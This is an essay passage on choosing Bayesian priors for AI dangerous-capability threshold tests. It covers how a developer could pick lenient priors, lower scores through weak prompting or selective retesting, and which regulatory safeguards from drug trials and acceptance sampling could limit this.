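A prior that is flat on one scale is usually not flat on another. R. A. Fisher raised this problem with uniform priors in 1956, as Agresti recounts in a seminar on the history of these methods. The uniform prior treats a success rate between 0 and 5% as being as likely as one between 50% and 55%. The Jeffreys prior puts more probability near 0 and 100%, so the model starts with a 14% chance of being below the threshold, compared with 5% under the uniform prior. It then needs only 38 straight failures to pass, instead of 58.

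The same problem affects the continuous case. Suppose a model's measured time horizon is 6 hours, with a standard uncertainty of one doubling, and the threshold is 20 hours. If the prior is flat in doublings, the exceedance probability is 4.1% and the model passes. If it is flat in hours, the probability is 14.8% and the model fails. Every "no prior" figure in the running example also assumes a prior that is flat on a particular scale.

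A flat prior can also be a strong assumption without anyone noticing. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the share of daughters seemed 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents. With a flat prior, the probability that attractive parents really have more daughters is 99.2%. But a prior based on how little the proportion of girls at birth varies between populations shrinks the best estimate of the difference to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Gelman and colleagues also warn that a default prior needs more care when every trial has the same result, as when a model fails every attempt.

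Vague priors can be manipulated too, and rare events make this easier. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) shows that a prior with the right mean can still put most of its probability close to zero. For instance, Beta(0.01,0.19) puts more than half of its probability on success rates so small that the model would never succeed in practice, even though it looks neutral because its mean is exactly at the 5% threshold and it has only as much weight as a fifth of one attempt. Under this prior, a model passes after a single failed attempt, because the probability that it exceeds the threshold is then 2.7%.

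Experts disagree about the best default prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and use all the available information. Statlect's *Uninformative prior* quotes a third view, from Kass and Wasserman, that people choose default priors by public agreement, "much like units of length and weight". This view seems right to me. A regulator can reasonably impose the uniform prior as a convention, which would stop developers from choosing their own, but would not make the prior neutral.

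### Prompts, tasks and cut-offs

Defenders of priors reply that assessors can also influence the verdict in many other ways. The textbook chapter *Considering Prior Distributions* argues that priors are no more subjective than the many other assumptions in an analysis.

The test score and the threshold can affect the verdict as much as the prior does. When the prior and the measurement are equally uncertain (u_0 = u_m), lowering the score by one point lowers the estimate by half a point, as does lowering the prior mean by one point. Raising the threshold by one point has the same effect on the verdict as lowering either of them by two points. Prompts, tools and scoring rules can also change scores substantially, as a different scaffold did for Claude Opus 4.6 and the scoring of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. These choices matter more when the test is more precise, because the score then gets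 more weight.

A prior is also easier to inspect than the quality of the prompting. Even if a developer publishes only the model's score, u_m and a normal posterior, readers can recover the prior using Held and colleagues' equations. For example, if the score is 96 with u_m = 4 and the posterior is centred on 93 with u = 2.83, the prior must have had a mean of 90 and u_0 = 4. Readers can then substitute their own prior. To find out whether a better prompt would have raised the score, they would need access to the model.

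Critics answer that a prior takes no effort to change. Rerunning a test with a weaker scaffold takes computing power and leaves logs, whereas a developer who knows the score can try a thousand priors in a second. This is a good argument against choosing the prior after seeing the score, but it applies equally to the 5% cut-off and to the rule for scoring cheating. The speed also helps outsiders, who can try a thousand priors of their own.

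On balance, the defenders are right that priors aren't the only choice open to abuse. The freedom to choose one still adds risk, because a developer can combine weak prompting with a low prior and benefit from both.

### The guaranteed error rate

The critics also answer that using a prior gives up the guarantee limiting how often a model above the threshold passes. As the previous section showed, a model just above the threshold passes 5% of the time without a prior and about 57% of the time with the prior centred on 90. With the prior under which a score of 104 passes, the rate is about 85%.

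Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials are typically not possible*, prove that no method avoids this in simple one-sided tests. Once the past data are fixed, any rule that uses them is equivalent to a rule about the new data alone with a different cut-off. In the running example, restoring the 5% guarantee would mean lowering the limit on the exceedance probability from 5% to 0.17%. The pass mark would then be 93.4, the same as without a prior, so the prior would have no effect on the verdict. *Bayesian methods*, by the planners of a sepsis trial, also states that an informative prior has no advantage if strict control of this error is the main concern.

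The problem can be worse when a trial compares two groups and uses past data for only one of them. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, note that the type I error rate can approach 100% if the past data are misleading enough. They propose a cap on the error rate that still allows some benefit from the prior.

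Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, think this is the wrong standard. They call error rates at a single fixed true value "a distraction" when the prior is informative, because Bayesian probabilities are correct on average over the prior. They also find it artificial to hold the past data fixed while assuming a true value that conflicts with those data. In the running example, the 57% applies to a model just above 100, and under the prior centred on 90, only 0.6% of models are above 100. If the analyst doubts the past data, Friede and Röver would rather change how those data are modelled than change the cut-off.

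This is a good defence of a prior chosen honestly, but it doesn't answer the tuning objection. An average over the prior is only as good as the prior, and here the developer picked it. Suppose the developer uses a prior mean of 90 when models like this one actually average 98. It will calculate that about 0.3% of the models that pass are above the threshold, when the true figure is 15.5%. The critics are therefore right that outsiders shouldn't rely on a guarantee based on a prior chosen by an interested party.

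The 5% error rate of a test without a prior depends on scores scattering evenly around the model's true capability. If weak prompting lowers every score by 6 points, a model just above the threshold passes 44% of the time instead of 5%. A regulator that bans priors to keep the 5% error rate would still need evidence that the developer drew out the model's full ability.

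## Ways to stop priors being chosen for their verdict

A regulator that accepts priors needs some way to stop developers from choosing conveniently low ones. Most of the known safeguards come from medical trials, factory inspection and safety-critical software, and using them for capability thresholds is still only a proposal. (Figures for AI models in this section are invented.)

### Fixing the prior before the test

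The simplest safeguard is to make the developer commit to a prior before anyone runs the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how drug companies should do this in a non-binding draft from January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft is for companies that want a Bayesian analysis to support a drug's approval. A company should put the full prior in the trial's protocol and justify it. It should set its criteria for including past studies before it searches for them, explain why it left any source out, and include evidence that the drug may not work. It should also tell the FDA what it did to avoid picking the most favourable studies.

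The company should also state how many patients' worth of information the prior contains and plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. The FDA is particularly wary of priors that are too strong. If a company used adult results at full strength in a trial on children, the adult data would often determine the trial's conclusion regardless of the children's results. The FDA therefore often prefers a prior centred near the adult result but with more uncertainty.

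Registering a prior before the test does little on its own to stop a developer from choosing a favorable one. Suppose the evidence supports a prior mean of 98, with u_0 = u_m = 4, which gives the developer a 17% chance of passing the 5% rule. If it registers a mean of 90 instead, its chance rises to 68%. If it could wait for the score and then pick the most helpful mean that the conflict check wouldn't flag, its chance would be 70%, only two percentage points higher. The difference is small because a lower prior mean helps the developer whatever the score is. Registration matters more for choices where the best option depends on the score, such as whether to add a wide component to the prior.

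The FDA's questions about sources are therefore more useful here than the registration date. A regulator could go further and prescribe a formula, such as a regression on every earlier model that took the test, so that the developer has no prior mean to choose. But a fixed formula can't account for a new training method. Evans (2026) suggests in *Theory of Statistical Inference* preparing a series of progressively weaker priors in advance. If the data conflict with the first, the assessor moves along the series until the conflict disappears.

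All this takes time. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, feared companies would find parts of the FDA's draft too burdensome. AI developers would probably complain more, since they sometimes release new models less than three months apart.

Registration is also easier to cheat in AI than in medicine, because a developer can often run a capability test privately before registering a prior, while a drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret. The developer can also repeat the test on fresh tasks and report only the lowest score. A model just above the threshold passes a single test 5% of the time without any prior, but it would have a 51% chance of passing if the developer ran 14 tests this way. To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep the tasks and run the test itself.

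### A prior for each side

Another approach is to let the developer keep its prior but give the public a separate one. Uhlig and colleagues develop this approach for factory lots in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024). In their example, a lot conforms if at most 10% of its items are bad, and the buyer wants at most a 5% risk that an accepted lot doesn't conform.

The buyer's prior is Beta(1,9), with a mean right at the 10% limit. The producer knows its own factory and uses Beta(1,26), with a mean of 3.7%. The lot passes after 20 good items in a row with the buyer's prior, but after 3 with the producer's. That difference of 17 is also the difference between 26 and 9, so the producer is in effect claiming to have already seen 17 more good items than the buyer has, and the buyer can reasonably ask for evidence of them.

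Uhlig and colleagues describe a negotiation in which the buyer proposes testing 20 items and accepting the lot only if all are good. The producer calculates from its own prior that this plan has a 37.5% chance of rejecting a conforming lot, and proposes testing 3 instead. The buyer can then agree to a smaller sample, but may rely entirely on its own prior if the producer can't support its optimistic prior with monitoring data, certificates or past inspections. Uhlig and colleagues admit that the producer may be unwilling or unable to disclose what it really believes.

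Medical statisticians use a similar pair of priors. A sceptical prior gives a low probability to a drug having a large effect, and an enthusiastic one gives a high probability to some benefit. The FDA considers a sceptical prior natural after a run of failed trials of related drugs, but notes that such priors haven't been standard practice. In a trial that can stop early, a sceptical prior makes it harder to declare success too soon, and an enthusiastic one makes it harder to give up too soon, so the evidence for either decision has to be strong enough to convince someone inclined to doubt it.

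When Wilson and Farrow use separate priors to plan and judge a hardware test, the planning prior is the producer's, because the producer bears the cost of failing. If the producer doesn't know which prior the customer will use, it can assign probabilities to several candidates and plan a test that would probably satisfy the customer.

Suppose a developer's prior has a mean of 90 and a regulator's has a mean of 98, both with u_0 = 4. A verdict is accepted only if it holds under both priors.

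| Test | Score | Exceedance probability, developer's prior | Exceedance probability, regulator's prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_m = 4 | 96 | 0.7% | 14.4% | No verdict |
| u_m = 2 | 96 | 0.2% | 2.2% | Pass |

With the shorter test, the model passes under both priors if it scores below 92.7 and fails under both if it scores above 100.7. Scores in the 8-point range between give no verdict, and the regulator would treat the model as above the threshold until more testing produced one. With four times as many tasks, this range shrinks to 2 points. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test, which it wouldn't have if its own prior were enough.

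More harmless models fail when they must pass under both priors. If the developer's prior is correct, 97% of harmless models would pass the shorter test under that prior alone, but only 68% would pass under both.

Under this rule, a model can never pass on the developer's prior alone, so the developer gains little by setting it too low. That prior still affects when a model fails outright, which is useful because a developer can hardly object to a fail under its own prior. The incentive is instead to skew the regulator's prior. An overcautious regulator could set the mean at 110, and a model would then have to score below 80.7 to pass. A developer could also supply selective evidence to a regulator that has no other source, in which case the regulator's prior would not really be independent.

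### The worst case over every acceptable prior

The two sides may agree on a few facts even if they don't agree on a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method used earlier for replacement software, requires only those facts.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They argue that an assessor who has to state a complete prior will add assumptions that nobody can justify. These assumptions may be harmless when data are plentiful, but they are dangerous when a test produces few failures or none. An assessor can more easily defend a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for statements of this form, a worst-case prior puts all its probability on two failure rates.

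In the pass/fail example, the threshold is a 5% success rate. Suppose everyone agrees only that there is an 80% probability that the model's success rate is at most 1%. A Beta(1,160) prior fits this, but it also gives the model only a 0.03% chance of exceeding 5%, so the model would pass without being tested. Nobody agreed to the 0.03% figure, which came from the shape of the curve.

The worst-case prior puts the 80% at exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 5%, where a dangerous model is most likely to fail every attempt. After n straight failures, the exceedance probability is

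0.2 × 0.95^n / (0.2 × 0.95^n + 0.8 × 0.99^n)

After 50 failures, the probability that the model's capability exceeds the limit is 3.1%, so the model passes. Passing requires at least 38 failures in a row. If the agreed prior probability that the model is within the limit were 50% instead of 80%, passing would require 72.

Very reliable systems can require a much larger increase in testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that safety software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a flat prior, the software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to support the claim with 99% probability. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the flat prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000.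 In the worst case consistent with those three probabilities, the software needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

One failure raises the requirement to 9,229 demands under the flat prior and 52,320 in the worst case. If the upper boundary were 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a single failure would make the claim impossible to support, however many successes followed. The worst case would then keep the failure rate at the boundary, which is too high for the claim. Salako and Muhammad argue that this strict result correctly shows how little the agreed facts can support.

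The method improves on arguing about a whole curve because people have to agree on only one or two numbers, but they can still choose those numbers to get the verdict they want. Raising the agreed probability from 80% to 90% cuts the required failures from 38 to 19. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this probability on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved as good as promised, but few AI models have such a record.

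An assessor must also find the worst case again for each new claim, because a prior that is cautious for one claim may be lenient for another. The calculation protects only against bad priors and still assumes that the attempts are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably.

### Checking the pass rate in advance

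A regulator can also check a prior's effect, regardless of where the prior came from. Before the test, the regulator calculates how often the proposed rule would pass models at different capability levels.

| True capability | No prior | Prior mean 90 | Prior mean 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 96 | 26% | 88% | 20% |
| Just above 100 | 5% | 57% | 3% |
| 104 | 0.4% | 20% | 0.2% |

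The third row is the concern. A regulator could set a cap like the one Calderazzo and colleagues propose, for example at 20%. With u_0 = u_m = 4, that cap rules out any prior mean below 94.1. The developer can still argue for a lower mean, but doing so won't change the verdict.

Like Friede and Röver, the statistician Frank Harrell objects to such limits. Ji (2026) reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that Harrell thinks tying Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates causes confusion.

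The FDA allows Bayesian rules with or without such an error-rate limit. It considers these limits appropriate for some complex trials that don't use outside data, but not necessarily for trials with informative priors. It also advises against using the rise in the error rate to measure how much a prior borrows from outside data, because that calculation assumes the drug has no effect while the prior makes an effect likely.

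For informative priors, the FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use to judge the result, from design priors, which describe what the drug's true effect might be. The company simulates many trials with effects drawn from a design prior, analyses each with the analysis prior, and counts how many of the successful trials involved a drug that worked. The FDA wants some of the design priors to be pessimistic. Simulations with a pessimistic design prior would have revealed the problem with the AI developer's prior in the earlier example, which had a mean of 90 when the models' true average was 98.

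Evans proposes a different check, which measures how much a prior biases the test for or against a hypothesis. Data count as evidence for a hypothesis if they raise its probability, and against it if they lower it. The bias against a hypothesis is the chance, calculated before the test, of failing to get evidence for it when it is true. The bias in favour is the chance of failing to get evidence against it when it is false by a meaningful amount. Changing the prior to reduce one bias increases the other, but collecting more data reduces both.

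Assessors may need more data than they expect. In one of Evans's examples, an assessor with a flat prior estimates a success rate and treats errors of 10 percentage points as meaningful. The bias in favour, which here is the chance that a meaningfully wrong rate still looks plausible, is 84% with 10 attempts and 35% with 100.

The next table adapts the definitions to the hypothesis that a model is at or below the threshold.

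| Quantity | Prior mean 90 | Prior mean 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in favour, for a model at 102 | 6% | 24% |
| Bias against, for a model at 98 | 70% | 38% |
| Chance that a model at 102 passes the 5% rule | 37% | 1% |

The lenient prior has the lower bias in favour, although it passes dangerous models far more often. An assessor who uses it is already 99.4% sure that the model is below the threshold, so only a score below 95.9 can make them surer. But the model passes with any score up to 100.7. If it scores 98, the exceedance probability nearly triples, from 0.6% to 1.7%, and the model still passes.

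A regulator could therefore also require that the test result lower the exceedance probability. With a prior mean of 90, this cuts the chance that a model just above 100 passes from 57% to 15%. It also discourages low priors, because the model must score lower to meet the new condition when the prior mean is lower. With u_0 = 4, the developer's best choice is a mean of about 93.4, which gives a borderline model only a 25% chance of passing. An overconfident prior weakens the protection, so the regulator would still need to set a minimum for u_0.

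These calculations cost almost nothing, but a developer that can't lower its prior any further can still lower the score with weak prompts.

### Scoring past probabilities

If assessors could learn whether a model was above the threshold as quickly and easily as weather forecasters learn whether it rained, a regulator could trust those with good records and discount the rest. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model was above the threshold and 0 if it wasn't. An assessor who wants the lowest average score does best by stating their real probability.

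Threshold decisions rarely produce such an outcome, because no demonstration can prove that a model that passed was below the threshold. Later evidence may also concern a slightly different question. If someone builds a better scaffold a year after the decision and the model then crosses the threshold, whether the original assessor was wrong depends on which tools the threshold was meant to cover.

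Even with perfect information about whether models exceed the threshold, evidence about an assessor's accuracy would accumulate slowly. Suppose the models one assessor passes have a 3% chance of exceeding the threshold, while another assessor states 3% when the true chance is 10%. If 20 models passed by one of them all turn out to be below the threshold, the odds that this assessor is the more accurate one rise only by a factor of 4.5. Raising the odds by a factor of 20 would take 40 models, all below the threshold. METR's time horizon forecasts have a longer public record than most, but the one bound checked earlier provided very little evidence.

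A regulator can get faster feedback by applying the conflict check to several of a developer's models together. Suppose the developer's last five models scored an average of 6 points above its prior means. If the priors were honest, an average gap at least this large in either direction would have about a 2% chance of occurring, given the running example's uncertainties.

But this checks only whether the developer can predict its own scores. If weak prompting lowers every score by 6 points, a prior that is 6 points too low will look accurate. The regulator would again need someone other than the developer to run the tests.

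### Making a bad prior expensive

A good scoring rule rewards honesty only if the assessor cares about nothing but the score, and a developer also cares about passing. Suppose it honestly believes that the exceedance probability is 20% but needs to report 5%. If it pays a fine equal to its Brier score multiplied by some amount K, the false report raises the expected fine by

K × (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 K

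To make honesty worthwhile, the fine K would have to be at least 44 times the value of passing, or 444 times if only one decision in ten is resolved. No regulator could collect a fine that large from a frontier model developer.

Alternatively, the regulator could charge for the test and let the developer decide whether to take it. Suppose the fee is 10% of what a pass is worth, and the regulator uses no prior. A developer that knows its model is just above the threshold has a 5% chance of passing, so it would lose money on average by applying. One that knows its model is at 96 has a 26% chance and would apply. The regulator can therefore learn something about what the developer believes from whether it applies.

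A fee stops working if the regulator accepts a prior mean of 90, because the borderline model then has a 57% chance of passing and the fee would have to exceed 57% of the value of a pass to deter the developer. Generous priors and cheap tests are therefore a bad combination. A fee also discourages a developer from retesting the same model until it passes.

The scheme works only if the developer knows its model's capability better than the regulator does and everyone knows roughly what a pass is worth. Both conditions are doubtful for a frontier model. A rich developer might also pay the fee for a model with almost no chance of passing if a pass would put the developer ahead of a competitor.

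Regulators could instead include financial costs and benefits in the decision rule. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* (2025) chooses the sample size and pass mark using the benefit of a good item, the damage from a bad one and the cost of testing. It describes the method as suitable for AI classification systems, where each correct classification counts as a good item. For a dangerous capability, though, the damage figure would be at least as hard to agree on as the prior, and the developer would have the same reason to keep it low.

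### Choosing a combination

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the prior before the test | Fitting the prior to the score | Delay, and a prior that may be out of date | Register a low prior, or run the test privately first |
| A prior for each side | Passing on the developer's optimism alone | More harmless models held up | Give the regulator selective evidence |
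| Worst case over agreed facts | Hidden assumptions in the prior's shape | Often many more tests | Overstate the agreed facts |
| Checking the pass rate in advance | Priors that often pass dangerous models | Some of the prior's benefit | Weaken the test |
| Scoring past probabilities | Repeated optimism | Years of records | Lower the scores as well as the priors |
| Fees and fines | Hopeless applications and repeated retesting | A heavier burden on small developers | Pay |

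A separate prior for the regulator and a cap on the pass rate seem the best place to start. Both are easy to calculate, and neither requires the regulator to work out what the developer really believes. The cap also limits the damage if the regulator's prior turns out to be too low. The worst-case calculation is more useful when the two sides can't agree on a prior, as may happen with the first model from a new training method.

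Four of the six entries in the last column involve the test or the evidence rather than the prior. If the developer alone runs the tests and decides which results to share, it can get around most of these rules without changing its prior.
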